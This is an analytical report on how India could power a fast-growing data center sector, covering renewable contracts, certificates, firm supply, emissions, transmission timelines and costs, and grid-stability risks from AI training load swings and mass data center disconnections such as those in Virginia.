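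Some companies own power plants or partner with a power producer. Fazal (2026) reports in *India AI Data Centres to Drive 191 TWh Power Demand* that the data center operator CtrlS is working with NTPC Green Energy, part of a state-controlled power company, on up to 2 GW of renewable capacity, and that Meta is seeking nearly 1 GW in India. Adani and Reliance build both power plants and data centers.

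Large technology companies often prefer contracts that deliver no electricity to their buildings. The solar or wind farm sells its output on a power exchange, and the technology company pays the difference between the exchange price and an agreed price. In return, the company can count the power as its own. Jain told Bloomberg that most of these customers want to keep this option. CleanMax has contracts for 1.8 GW with companies including Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon, and says that is about a third of such deals in India over three years. That would put the total at about 5.4 GW, a small fraction of the 84 GW in the worked example.

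A company can also buy renewable energy certificates, each of which represents one megawatt-hour of renewable generation, but the market is small. Traders exchanged 3.2 million certificates in April to June 2026, 71% fewer than a year earlier. Those certificates represent 3.2 TWh, while the full 26.3 GW of data centers would use about 34 TWh in a quarter at a 60% load factor.

### What a certificate does not show

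A renewable energy certificate doesn't show that clean power was available when the buyer used electricity. A solar farm in Rajasthan can earn one at noon in March, and a data center in Mumbai can use it to offset power it uses on a July night. The certificate also doesn't show that the purchase led anyone to build a plant, since the farm may have been running for years.

A 1 GW data center that buys the full output of 4 GW of solar farms, with no storage, could report that it runs entirely on renewable power, because its purchases over a year equal its consumption. But on an average day it would use 9 GWh while the sun shines and 15 GWh at other times, when most of the supply comes from coal. Generating power for those other hours would emit roughly 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

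The solar farms also send 15 GWh a day to other customers at midday. If that power replaces coal, it avoids at least as much carbon dioxide as the data center causes at night, and the company's claim is fair as an average. If coal plants are at their minimum output, the extra solar displaces other solar power instead and avoids no carbon dioxide. On 25 April coal plants were already close to that minimum. Annual matching therefore becomes less meaningful as India builds more solar, unless storage grows with it.

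The rules for reporting emissions may become stricter. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard most companies use, is under revision, and TransitionZero says the drafters increasingly favor hourly accounting. A technology company that expects this change has a reason to pay for storage or round-the-clock contracts now.

### Coal, gas and nuclear as firm supply

Firm supply means power that is available whenever the customer needs it. Even if renewable plants meet 70 or 80% of the data centers' demand, something else must be ready to supply nearly all their power on a windless night.

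Coal is the most likely choice, because most of the plants already exist. India had 230.8 GW of coal capacity in mid-2026 and mines most of its own coal. The CEA expects coal capacity to reach 315 GW by 2035-36 and the plants to run at 62 to 65% of capacity, according to Power Peak Digest, so they could generate more in most hours. Meeting the night peak is harder, because about 42 GW of coal capacity was idle at the highest non-solar demand, some of it broken down or under repair, and data centers drawing 21 GW would use about half of that.

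New coal plants also take years to build. In June 2026, S&P Global counted 23.4 GW of coal capacity in development, with only 1.2 GW due by December. The CEA's target requires about 84 GW more. States are undecided about how much to order. Rajasthan scrapped a 3.2 GW thermal power tender in June 2026 after regulators and activists questioned the need for it, then reissued it about two months later.

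Gas plants can change their output quickly, so they would work well as backup. India has 20.1 GW of them, and they ran at only 14.76% of capacity in 2025-26, according to the Central Electricity Authority (CEA)'s *Energy Generation, Programme, and Plant Load Factor* (2026). But gas is expensive. Liquefied natural gas delivered to western India cost about $21 per million British thermal units in late July 2026, during the conflict in West Asia. An efficient plant burns about 7 million British thermal units per megawatt-hour, so the fuel alone would cost about Rs 14 per kilowatt-hour, nearly three times the price of the round-the-clock solar contract. A data center could afford that for a few dozen hours a year but not every night. The CEA plans no significant new gas capacity.

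Nuclear plants run day and night without direct carbon emissions, so in theory they suit data centers well. In 2025 Parliament passed the SHANTI Act, which lets private companies build and run nuclear plants under license. The Act limits liability for an accident to 300 million Special Drawing Rights, the IMF's unit of account, or to an amount the government sets. The government told Parliament it would support AI and data centers by enabling small modular and micro reactors, according to Construction World's *India Data Centre Capacity Expands to 1500 MW*.

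Few of those reactors will be ready in time. The government aims to have at least five Indian-designed small reactors by 2033, after the forecast year. For large reactors, official dates conflict. The Press Information Bureau gives 22.38 GW of nuclear capacity by 2031-32, up from 8.78 GW now, while the CEA's plan doesn't reach 22 GW until 2035-36. The CEA's date is more believable, because the earlier one would require India to add one and a half times its present nuclear capacity in less than six years. Even if that happened, the new reactors' output would average about 10 GW, half of what the data centers would draw in the 80% case, and other customers would also need that power.

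### Emissions

The Central Electricity Authority's *CO2 Baseline Database for the Indian Power Sector* (2024) gives average emissions of 0.727 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour for the whole grid in 2023-24, and 0.962 tonnes for coal and gas plants alone. The table compares the 2023-24 grid with a mix of 75% renewable power and 25% coal or gas power, which is close to what the studies above find affordable. The table counts renewable power as free of emissions.

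| Electricity used in a year | 2023-24 grid mix | 75% renewable |
|---|---|---|
| 44 TWh (10 GW at 50%) | 32 million tonnes | 11 million tonnes |
| 97 TWh (17 GW at 65%) | 70 million tonnes | 23 million tonnes |
| 138 TWh (26.3 GW at 60%) | 100 million tonnes | 33 million tonnes |
| 184 TWh (26.3 GW at 80%) | 134 million tonnes | 44 million tonnes |

At the same average rate, India's present electricity use causes about 1.24 billion tonnes of emissions a year, so another 100 million tonnes would be an 8% increase.

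The grid-mix column probably overstates emissions for 2031-32, because the grid is getting cleaner. Under the CEA's plan, fossil fuels' share of generation should fall from 66% in 2026-27 to 51% in 2035-36. If the decline is steady, the grid will emit an average of about 0.56 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour in 2031-32, and generating 138 TWh would emit 77 million tonnes instead of 100 million. But an average understates the effect of a new load that mainly makes coal plants generate more at night. If coal and gas plants supplied all of the extra power, emissions would be 133 million tonnes.

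Carbon Brief's *India's power-sector CO2 falls for only second time in half a century* found that the sector's emissions could peak before 2030 if clean capacity and electricity demand grow as expected. Data centers that rely on the grid at night would delay or raise that peak unless developers add storage at the same pace.

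## Can the transmission network be ready in time, and who pays for it?

India can probably build the main lines for the data centers likely to open by 2031-32, but late substations could delay individual campuses. A new high-voltage scheme takes about three and a half years from approval to operation if all goes well, while a data center takes two to two and a half. Companies pay for equipment that only they use, and all users of the network share the remaining cost, including that of capacity built for data centers that never open.

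### From a solar farm to a server

Power from a solar farm near Bikaner, in the desert state of Rajasthan, passes through several substations before it reaches a data center in Mumbai. The farm sends its output at 220 or 400 kilovolts (kV) to a pooling station, which collects power from many plants. Transformers there raise the voltage to 765 kV for the long interstate lines. Near Mumbai, other substations lower the voltage to 400 and then 220 kV, and Maharashtra's network carries the power to the data center's substation.

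The high voltage reduces losses. To deliver the same power, a 765 kV line carries only 29% of the current of a 220 kV line. The heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so the same wire loses about one twelfth as much.

Planners measure lines in circuit kilometers, so a 100 km line with two circuits on the same towers counts as 200. They measure transformer capacity in megavolt-amperes (MVA) or gigavolt-amperes (GVA), and 1 MVA can serve roughly 1 MW of data center load.

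### Two ways to connect

A data center can connect through the state network, as most large factories do. The state then draws the power from the interstate network under its own General Network Access (GNA) and must request more access as its demand grows. Maharashtra's electricity regulator has approved a new 400/220 kV substation on the state network at Ambernath, near Mumbai, for a data center park by the property company Lodha, according to Construction World's *Maharashtra Approves Transmission For Rs 1.3 tn Data Centre Park*. The substation would serve nearly 3 GW of load.

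A data center company can instead connect directly to the interstate network if its load is at least 50 MW. It applies for general network access (GNA) to the Central Transmission Utility, which checks whether a nearby substation has spare capacity and then grants access from a given date. The company provides bank guarantees and builds its own line to the substation.

Support Properties, which plans a 1.4 GW data center in Navi Mumbai, took this route for half of its load. It filed 14 applications for 50 MW each between 30 May and 22 June 2024, according to the Central Electricity Regulatory Commission's *Record of Proceedings* (2025). The utility granted them on 24 October, four to five months later, and gave 1 January 2027 as the tentative date for the shared equipment. By then, the company would have waited about 31 months from its first application.

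In January 2025 the company asked to cancel its 700 MW of grid access. The utility accepted in March and prepared to collect the guarantees, but in April the company asked for its access back because market conditions had changed. It argued that its withdrawal had cost the utility nothing. In February 2026 the commission let the company keep the 700 MW on a revised timeline, according to SolarQuarter's *CERC Allows SPPL To Continue 700 MW GNA* (2026). Planners therefore went about a year without knowing whether the load would come.

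The company reserved the capacity with guarantees of only Rs 21 crore (about $2.3 million), while a 700 MW data center would cost more than $10 billion at the cost per megawatt Google has budgeted for Visakhapatnam. Britain may require more from developers. To deter speculative projects, *Curate* (July 2026), a consultation by the British energy regulator Ofgem, proposed a commitment fee for data centers and milestones for those in the connection queue. A similar fee in India would make the 17 GW of connection applications a better guide to what developers will build.

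### Data centers open sooner than lines

If no substation nearby has room, the Central Transmission Utility designs a new scheme and the National Committee on Transmission reviews it. The Ministry of Power then notifies large schemes, and a state-owned agency runs an auction to choose the builder. In the Kandla case, the review and auction took six months. Construction now usually takes another 36 months, according to the Central Electricity Authority's *Minutes of the 41st Meeting of National Committee on Transmission* (2026). In May the committee extended the schedule for one scheme in Andhra Pradesh from 30 months to 36.

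| Project | Starting point | Operation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance's 168 MW building for Meta | Agreement, June 2026 | Mid-2028 | 2 years |
| Google's first phase in Visakhapatnam | Groundbreaking, April 2026 | Late 2028 | About 2.5 years |
| Voltage-control equipment at existing northern substations | Start of construction | Not dated | 2 years |
| Lines for 6 GW of solar at Bikaner | Start of construction | Not dated | 3 years |
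| Lines for 6.5 GW of renewables near Jamnagar | Committee's approval, January 2026 | March 2030 | 4 years 2 months |

The table shows planned times, and lines often open late. The Khetri-Narela line from Rajasthan to Delhi was due in November 2023 but opened in December 2025, according to Power Peak Digest's *33 GW stuck in Rajasthan and Gujarat renewable zones*. S.R. Narasimhan, an expert member of the transmission committee, complained in May that planning studies don't allow for such delays.

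A transmission scheme that takes six months to award and 36 months to build would need approval by September 2028 to open before the end of March 2032. If it ran two years late, it would have needed approval by September 2026. There is therefore still time to connect the campuses already announced, but not much if a line is seriously delayed. A data center first proposed in 2029 could open in time only where the lines and substations already have spare capacity.

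The timing is tight in Visakhapatnam. In August 2025 the committee recommended a Rs 8,386 crore scheme to serve green hydrogen factories there, including a large new substation at Pendurthi. In June 2026 the scheme was still with the agency that runs the auctions, according to the Central Electricity Authority (2026). If the agency chose a builder at the end of 2026 and construction took 36 months, the substation would open about a year after Google's first phase. Google can't count on it for those first buildings, although the area has other lines.

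### What India plans to build

The Rs 9.16 lakh crore plan for 2022-32 covers more than 191,000 circuit kilometers of lines and about 1,270 GVA of transformers. Parliamentary answers from March, including the Ministry of Power's *Water Crisis in the Coal Sector* (2026), give the size of the network now and in 2032 and what India has added since 2014, which together show how much faster it has to build.

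| At 220 kV and above | Early 2026 | Target for 2032 | Needed per year | Average per year since 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 504,000 circuit km | 648,000 circuit km | 24,000 | 18,000 |
| Transformers | 1,429 GVA | 2,345 GVA | 150 GVA | 76 GVA |
| Transfer capacity between regions | 120 GW | 168 GW | 8 GW | 7 GW |

India needs to build lines about 30% faster than before and install transformers twice as fast. The July reply to Parliament, as reported by Financial Express, listed about 70,000 circuit kilometers of lines (about half of those remaining) and 520 GVA of transformers (57% of those remaining) as already under construction. The lines between regions look most likely to be finished on schedule, since their target requires little more than the usual pace.

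A longer plan, the Central Electricity Authority's *Transmission Plan for Integration of over 900 GW Non-Fossil Fuel Capacity* (2026), adds 137,500 circuit kilometers of lines and 828 GVA of transformers over the ten years to 2035-36, at a cost of Rs 7.93 lakh crore. The two plans overlap between 2026 and 2032, so their costs cannot be added together. The CEA expects to need only 786 GW of non-fossil capacity by 2035-36, but planned lines for more than 900 GW because it expects problems in carrying out some schemes.

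Lines for 275 GW of this capacity are in service, and builders are working on lines for another 231 GW. The rest is less certain. The government has yet to settle how to finance one part of it, a program of lines within 13 states for 135 GW of renewable plants, according to Power Peak Digest's *CEA outlines transmission roadmap for 900 GW non-fossil capacity by 2035-36*.

Both national plans mainly cover lines that carry power out of the regions that produce it. The 900 GW plan mentions data centers as a new kind of load, but its schemes connect solar, wind, hydroelectric and nuclear plants. A data center also needs substations and lines at the receiving end, and the states are responsible for much of that work.

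Andhra Pradesh has the largest state transmission plan for data centers. In June 2026, its officials reviewed a network around Visakhapatnam designed for more than 15 GW of data center load by 2034 (Ilyas, 2026, *AP Unveils Power Roadmap to Support 15GW Data Centre Demand*). Google, Reliance, CtrlS, Tata Consultancy Services' HyperVault and the infrastructure company GMR have shown interest in building there. But 15 GW is more than half of the national forecast for 2031-32 and close to the upper end of what all of India is likely to have by then. The state has reason to plan for growth, since a company can choose a site with power over one without it, but building the whole network before companies sign contracts would be risky.

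The CEA also wants data centers to have more reliable connections. Its draft planning criteria class them as "critical loads", like hospitals, airports, railways and refineries, according to Power Peak Digest's *CEA proposes major updates to transmission planning norms*. Planners would have to provide 100% redundancy and, where feasible, two separate sources of supply. A 1 GW campus would need 2 GW of line and transformer capacity at its end of the network, so that half could fail without cutting the supply. The draft was open for comment until 8 June 2026.

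Large customers and power producers have asked the central regulator to allow dual connections for big consumers, but Grid India and the CEA oppose this because it would complicate operation and planning. Their opposition doesn't necessarily conflict with the CEA's draft criteria, because a campus could get both supplies from different substations on the same network.

### Transformers, land and queues

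The largest transformers take almost as long to arrive as some data centers take to build. The Ministry of Power puts delivery times at 11 to 15 months for 220 kV transformers, around 15 months for 400 kV and 20 to 24 months for 765 kV. In March, the ministry expected three substation projects in Tamil Nadu to open six to nine months late because their transformers had not arrived. One is at Oragadam, an industrial area near Chennai, the city with the largest share of sites in the government's first data center count.

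Indian manufacturers can make 375 GVA of transformers a year and expect to reach about 690 GVA by 2027-28. The high-voltage network needs only about 150 GVA a year, so a lack of factory capacity alone doesn't explain the delays. Manufacturers also supply power plants, industry and local networks. The ministry reports shortages of special steel, insulation and bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current into a transformer.

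Foreign data centers compete for some of this equipment. One Indian manufacturer won a Rs 900 crore export order from an American data center customer, according to a Macquarie Research report cited by Financial Express. Macquarie also found a worldwide shortage of high-voltage equipment, so Indian utilities may not be able to resolve a delay by importing it.

Finding a route for the lines can be just as slow. A planned 765 kV line from Nasik to Alephata, in Maharashtra, ran too close to the Giant Metrewave Radio Telescope near Pune, whose operator requires high-voltage lines to stay at least 15 km from its antennas. The new route is 145 km long instead of 100 km. Together with other changes, it raised the cost of the scheme by 24%, from Rs 2,763 crore to Rs 3,418 crore, according to the Central Electricity Authority. Planners also had to use more compact gas-insulated equipment for two new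 line connections because an existing substation had no space for ordinary ones.

The Central Transmission Utility says it can't plan lines for about 60 GW of projects in the connection queue that already have approval in principle, including 33 GW in renewable zones such as Bikaner and Khavda. It blames slow growth in demand, too much solar power at midday, states that have not asked for more GNA, and uncertainty about future demand from green hydrogen and data centers. Planners want firm demand before they approve a line, but a developer may not commit to a campus until it knows when the line will be ready.

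The utility has asked for the right to close applications it can't serve. That would clear some of the queue but would not speed up the remaining approvals. In a case about a 162 MW wind and solar project, the central regulator also criticized the utility for issuing final grants late, according to Power Peak Digest's *CERC order highlights risks for renewable developers*.

Narasimhan told the committee that delays in building transmission lines from wind and solar plants in Rajasthan and Gujarat had forced nearly 11 GW of them to curtail more than 90% of their output. A data center in Mumbai could have a finished grid connection and a contract with one of these plants, yet still receive coal power because the line from the plant had not been built.

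### Near the city or near the solar farms?

Most data centers are being built far from the best places for renewable power. Mumbai and Hyderabad lead in planned data center capacity, but their states, Maharashtra and Telangana, have only 34 GW of the 608 GW of solar and wind potential that the government has mapped for the interstate network. Rajasthan and Gujarat have 396 GW, or 65%.

Companies choose cities mainly for their data networks and customers. The operator CapitaLand advertises that its Navi Mumbai site is close to the financial center, more than ten subsea cable landing stations, and customers who need fast responses, according to Data Center Map's *CapitaLand Data Centre, Mumbai 01*. Cities also have workers, spare parts and more than one power line.

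Network delay matters less for AI than for payments or trading. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond through optical fiber, so a round trip between Mumbai and Bikaner in Rajasthan, about 1,000 km apart, takes about 10 milliseconds. A chatbot usually takes far longer than that to write an answer, and no customer is waiting while a model is trained. An AI campus could therefore run in Rajasthan with little loss of quality.

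The case for building data centers closer to the solar farms is that optical fiber costs far less than power lines over the same distance. The transmission scheme for 6 GW of solar at Bikaner will cost about Rs 31,200 crore, or Rs 5,200 crore per gigawatt. A data center that draws a constant 1 GW needs 4 GW of solar to match its yearly use, and at that rate the lines would cost Rs 20,800 crore, or about $2.2 billion. This is an upper estimate, since the same lines will also carry wind and battery power outside solar hours, and part of the money is for strengthening lines that are already overloaded.

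A campus in the desert would still need a strong grid connection, because without storage it would draw most of its electricity from the grid. Lines built to export solar power could supply some of that electricity, since they have spare capacity at night and can carry power in both directions. The CEA found 176 GW of spare capacity outside solar hours at pooling stations that are running or under construction, although wind and battery developers have applied for 105 GW of it. Planners would have to check that the stations could supply a large load as well as collect power.

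Moving the data centers would also do little to reduce the national midday solar surplus. The Central Transmission Utility expects a surplus of 48 to 95 GW in 2030-31 even if every line has enough capacity. A data center in Mumbai could use as much of that surplus as one in Bikaner. A desert site would help most where transmission lines are delayed, as they are for the 11 GW of curtailed plants.

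The coast of Gujarat offers a compromise. Reliance's site at Jamnagar is close to large renewable zones, and its Meta building will serve global operations instead of nearby customers. Visakhapatnam has plans for subsea cables, but data centers in the city will still depend on long transmission lines because most of Andhra Pradesh's solar and wind zones are on the other side of the state, around Kurnool and Anantapur.

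### Who pays for the lines?

The customer pays for equipment that serves nobody else. The Maharashtra regulator approved the Ambernath substation as a "dedicated distribution facility", which reserves it for the park's customers. Other electricity users don't have to pay for it if the park stays half empty, but they can't use the spare capacity either.

Everyone uses the interstate lines, so companies and states with GNA share the cost each month, largely in proportion to how much access they hold. A data center with 1 GW of access therefore pays for 1 GW even if it draws only 600 MW. As long as it pays, a large customer can lower everyone else's costs by taking on part of the bill for existing lines.

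The government's waiver of interstate transmission charges for solar and wind power makes it cheaper for a data center to buy from Rajasthan. The lines still cost the same to build, so users who buy other power have to cover the difference. For plants opened after June 2025, the waiver falls by 25 percentage points a year.

Changing suppliers can shift much more money. Indian distribution companies charge many businesses more than it costs to serve them and use the extra revenue to keep prices low for farms and poorer homes. A business that leaves under open access has to pay a surcharge that replaces some of this revenue. A 1 GW data center running at a 60% load factor uses 5.3 TWh a year, so a surcharge of one rupee per kilowatt-hour would cost it about Rs 526 crore a year. If the state waived the surcharge and the distribution company spread the loss over 80 TWh of annual sales to other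 customers, they would pay almost 7 paise (Rs 0.07) more per kilowatt-hour.

A distribution license may let a company avoid the surcharge. The Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that Indian Railways must pay it because the railways do not count as a distribution company, Power Peak Digest reported. Google may soon count as one in Visakhapatnam. The Andhra Pradesh cabinet has approved a license that lets Google buy power directly and distribute it on its 1 GW campus, according to Power Peak Digest's *Power Bytes*. If the license exempts Google, the local utility won't collect the surcharge that other large customers have to pay. But the utility's existing revenue won't fall, because Google was never its customer. The utility also wouldn't have to buy power for a campus that might open late.

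Taxpayers bear the cost when a state waives electricity duty, because the duty goes to the state government. For a campus using 5.3 TWh a year, each rupee of duty waived per kilowatt-hour costs the state Rs 526 crore annually. A state may gain if the campus would otherwise go elsewhere, but competing states can give away revenue from projects that would have come to India anyway. Maharashtra's lower tariff for data centers instead reduces what its distribution companies earn.

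### When the load doesn't arrive

The Rs 8,386 crore scheme in Visakhapatnam can serve as an example of an underused substation. It has four 1,500 MVA transformers, three of which could supply about 4.5 GW with the fourth in reserve. Suppose the owner recovers 12% of the construction cost, or Rs 1,006 crore, every year, and that charges would cover exactly this amount if customers signed up for the full 4.5 GW. Customers would then pay Rs 224 crore a year per gigawatt, or 43 paise per kilowatt-hour at a 60% load factor.

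If fewer customers come than expected, some of the cost will go unpaid. The table compares sharing the unpaid part across India's entire electricity requirement of 1,707.5 TWh with charging it to a single state that uses 80 TWh.

| Load that signs up | Paid by that load | Left for others | Shared by all of India | Charged to one state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 GW | Rs 1,006 crore | None | None | None |
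| 2.25 GW | Rs 503 crore | Rs 503 crore | 0.3 paise per kWh | 6 paise per kWh |
| 1 GW | Rs 224 crore | Rs 783 crore | 0.5 paise per kWh | 10 paise per kWh |
| None | None | Rs 1,006 crore | 0.6 paise per kWh | 13 paise per kWh |

An unused state network could noticeably raise local bills, while an unused interstate substation would cost each customer across India almost nothing. The actual charging formula is more complicated, but this result doesn't depend on it. At the same cost per gigawatt, Andhra Pradesh's network for 15 GW would cost about Rs 28,000 crore. If half of it went unused and the state's other customers had to cover the cost, they would pay about 21 paise more per kilowatt-hour. Building in phases would avoid most of this risk.

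Canceling a scheme before construction is much cheaper, but it can still affect other projects. Planners had expected to connect a renewable scheme in Gujarat to the Kandla line. When the Kandla load did not materialize, they had to redesign the scheme with a longer line, and its estimated cost rose by Rs 732 crore, or almost 10%.

Distribution companies face a larger risk from the power they buy in advance. Suppose a company signs a 25-year contract for 1 GW of coal power to serve a new campus, and Rs 3 per kilowatt-hour of the price is a fixed charge that it owes whether or not it takes the power. If the plant is available 85% of the time, the fixed charge is about Rs 2,230 crore a year, ten times the yearly network charge for 1 GW in the example above. The company could sell the unwanted power, especially in the evening when supply is short, but it would lose money whenever the market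 price was too low to cover the plant's full cost.

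## What could large data centers do to the stability of the grid?

India's grid could probably absorb the sudden loss of 1 to 2 GW of data center load, but voltages could rise too far in the state that lost it. AI training can also make a campus's load jump up and down every few seconds. Engineers know how to prevent most of these problems, but the Indian rules that would require data centers to do so are still in draft form.

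### Why supply has to match demand every second

Power lines store almost no electricity, so power plants must match what customers use at each moment. Any mismatch changes the grid's frequency, the number of cycles its alternating current completes per second. India's grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz), and the heavy rotors of its coal, hydroelectric and nuclear generators turn in step with it. If load suddenly exceeds supply, the rotors slow down as their kinetic energy supplies the difference, and frequency falls. If load suddenly drops, they speed up and frequency rises.

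Automatic controls then adjust the plants' output. The draft connection standards that the Central Electricity Authority (2026) published in July give plants half a second to start responding and about four more seconds to make most of the change.

Frequency is nearly the same across the country, but voltage differs from place to place. Voltage falls where lines are heavily loaded and rises when load disappears. A short circuit, which engineers call a fault, pulls voltage down sharply in the surrounding area until circuit breakers disconnect the damaged line.

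### Swings from AI training

To train a large AI model, tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) work in step. Each processes its share of the data, then they all exchange results before the next round begins. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) found that a GPU can draw close to its maximum power while calculating and close to idle power during the exchange. Researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and the chip designer NVIDIA measured this effect on a large production job. The drops can come once a second or once every tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job.

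The GPUs pause together, so their power swings add up. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) says NVIDIA's H100 chip draws 700 watts at full power and about 100 when idle. Losses in the power supply raise the swing on the grid to 667 watts per chip, or 67 MW for 100,000 chips. GPUs use a little over half of a server's power. At the same ratios, and with 40% added for cooling and losses, demand from a 1 GW campus running a single job would swing by about 300 MW.

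That is only 0.1% of India's record peak, too little to move the national frequency much. The greater danger is resonance. Every grid has natural frequencies at which power oscillates between regions or plants, and a load that pulses at one of them can build up the oscillation, like well-timed pushes on a playground swing. Choukse and colleagues measured most of the training load's variation between 0.2 and 3 Hz. This range overlaps with both sets of resonances they list, which are below 1 Hz for long lines between regions and from 1 to 2.5 Hz for neighboring power plants.

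In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida caused oscillations that stopped only when operators took it offline. The plant's swings were about 200 MW, smaller than those estimated for a 1 GW campus, and they caused no serious disruption. The engineers also warn of damage to turbine shafts, but the shaft resonances they list are at 7 Hz and above, and little of this training job's variation was at those frequencies.

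Only part of the forecast 26.3 GW would behave this way. AI makes up a little over half of the capacity Wood Mackenzie expects by 2030. Some of that will answer users' requests instead of training models, and millions of separate requests don't start and stop together.

Starting or ending a training job causes a larger but less frequent change in demand. The Asia Clean Energy Forum slides from the India Smart Grid Forum, an industry body, give an example of a campus whose demand falls from 500 MW to 100 MW within seconds to minutes. According to NVIDIA, power plants can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a jump in demand.

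### How companies can smooth the load

Software can fill the pauses with dummy calculations that keep the GPUs busy. Choukse and colleagues built such a system and kept the slowdown in training below 5%, but it wastes energy, and a fault in the dummy work can crash the real job. Software smoothing also completely removed the pulses on a large training cluster described in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026).

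Newer NVIDIA chips can do something similar in hardware by holding their power above a set floor. In a simulation based on the measured job, a floor at 90% of maximum power raised energy use by 10.5%. At that rate, a 1 GW campus that trained models all year at a 60% load factor would use roughly 0.5 TWh more. The hardware still leaves a swing of at least 20% of maximum power, because the chips can briefly exceed their rated maximum. If a grid operator allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, the company would have to reduce the swing further by other means.

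Batteries or capacitors in the server racks can charge during the pauses and discharge during the calculations. They waste little energy and can meet the strictest limits, but they cost more and take up space. Choukse and colleagues tested this option only in simulation. They recommend rack storage for the repeated swings and GPU controls for the start and end of a job. Without those controls, the start and end would require very large batteries.

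### How Virginia lost 1,500 MW

Smoothing doesn't help when a data center disconnects from the grid. When the grid's voltage drops, a data center's uninterruptible power supply (UPS) switches the servers to batteries almost instantly. This keeps the servers running but removes their load from the grid.

The best-documented case began at about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, when a lightning arrester, which protects against voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia. The details come from the *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid.

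Breakers disconnected the line within a twentieth of a second. Many faults on overhead lines clear by themselves, so automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line three times from each end. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another dip in voltage.

| Seconds after the first fault | Cause of the dip | Length of the dip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lightning arrester fails | 42 milliseconds |
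| 0.5 | Both ends reconnect | 66 milliseconds |
| 15.9 | First end reconnects | 58 milliseconds |
| 21.3 | Second end reconnects | 50 milliseconds |
| 76.2 | First end reconnects | 66 milliseconds |
| 81.7 | Second end reconnects | 59 milliseconds |

Voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal during the faults. An ordinary battery UPS returns the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But many of the data centers also had a control that typically moves the site to backup power after three dips within a minute and keeps it there until staff reconnect it by hand. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of load disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours.

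Data centers accounted for all of the roughly 1,500 MW lost, and utility equipment disconnected none of it. Some sites use a flywheel and a diesel engine for backup. Staff usually have to switch these systems back by hand, so they may account for part of the remaining 240 MW.

Frequency rose from 60 Hz, the American standard, to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The Asia Clean Energy Forum slides give a peak of 61.2 Hz, which does not match NERC's measurements. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, equipment that raises voltage.

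Changes to either the line equipment or the data centers could have prevented most of the loss. There would have been only two dips if the line equipment had stopped after its first attempt to reconnect, and most data centers would have returned within moments if they had not counted dips.

A larger loss followed on 22 July 2026. After a single fault on another 230 kV line in northern Virginia, data centers with 2,970 MW of load disconnected, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. Voltage then rose, causing another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total load fell by 3.8%, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, and its operators restored the balance within nine minutes. The data centers disconnected without repeated voltage dips, so removing the counters would not have been enough to prevent this loss.

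Data centers tend to disconnect together because companies copied the same protection designs across campuses, according to Amazon Web Services engineer Shalin Savalia in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. Each uninterruptible power supply worked as its owner intended, but nobody had coordinated thousands of them with the grid.

### What a "silent exit" would mean in India

On 17 February 2026 Samir Chandra Saxena, the chairman of Grid India, warned that data centers can make "silent exits" from the grid. He said that a sudden withdrawal of 1 to 1.5 GW, or even a couple of gigawatts, would create a disturbance, according to The Indian Express' *Can India’s power system keep up with the explosion in data centres?*

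India doesn't yet have enough data centers for a loss of that size, since all of them together draw only about 1 GW on average. The large campuses would make one possible. Google's site in Visakhapatnam could cause a 1 GW loss by itself if it were full. Debasish Mishra of Deloitte expects new data centers or clusters to draw about 2 GW each, according to Mint's *India’s data centre electricity demand makes planners go back to drawing board*.

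The table compares several losses with India's 270 GW peak and with a state that uses 80 TWh a year, an average of 9.1 GW. The loss in the last row is the size of the 2026 Virginia loss.

| Load lost | Share of 270 GW | Estimated rise in frequency | Share of the state's average load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 0.4% | 0.06 Hz | 11% |
| 1.5 GW | 0.6% | 0.09 Hz | 16% |
| 2 GW | 0.7% | 0.13 Hz | 22% |
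| 3.8 GW | 1.4% | 0.24 Hz | 42% |

The frequency estimates are rough. In 2024 the loss of 1.5 GW of demand raised frequency across the eastern American grid by 0.047 Hz, or 1 Hz for every 32 GW. India's grid is much smaller, so the table uses an assumed 1 Hz for every 16 GW. Even the largest loss would leave frequency below 50.5 Hz, the upper limit of the range in which the CEA's draft would require data centers to keep drawing full power.

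India's grid has also withstood larger shocks. Das reports in *India sees 68 major renewable sector grid disturbances* that it had 68 major disturbances at wind and solar sites between January 2022 and June 2025, with losses of up to 7 GW of generation. Those losses lowered the grid's frequency, but a rise could be harder to correct at midday, when many coal plants are already near their minimum output.

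The effect on a single state would be more serious. Lines that had been carrying 1.5 GW would suddenly be lightly loaded, and the voltage around them would rise. Power plants all over India would help correct the frequency, but only equipment near the campus could bring the voltage down. If the voltage rose far enough, other data centers nearby would disconnect too, as they did in Virginia in 2026. The second supply line the CEA wants for data centers would not prevent this, because a nearby fault can lower the voltage on both lines.

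By 2031-32, Mumbai could have enough data centers in one cluster to cause a sudden loss of demand as large as Virginia's. If the city keeps its 45% share of planned capacity as India reaches 10 to 17 GW, and its data centers run at 60% of their maximum, they will draw 2.7 to 4.6 GW. One fault could disconnect most of that demand if the sites are set to disconnect under similar conditions.

### Would ride-through rules work?

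Ride-through is the ability of equipment to stay connected during a brief disturbance. The CEA's draft would require it of consumers with at least 50 MW of capacity that take power through electronic converters, as most data centers do. They would have to stay connected through up to 15 voltage dips in five minutes, including at least six to below half of normal voltage. Once the voltage recovered, they would have one second to return to 90% of their earlier load, although grid operators could allow up to 10 seconds.

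These limits would cover the number of dips in the 2024 Virginia event, when six occurred in 82 seconds. A control that disconnects a site after three dips would therefore break the rule if each dip was within the draft's limits on depth and duration. Flywheel-and-diesel systems that need staff to switch them back would also break it.

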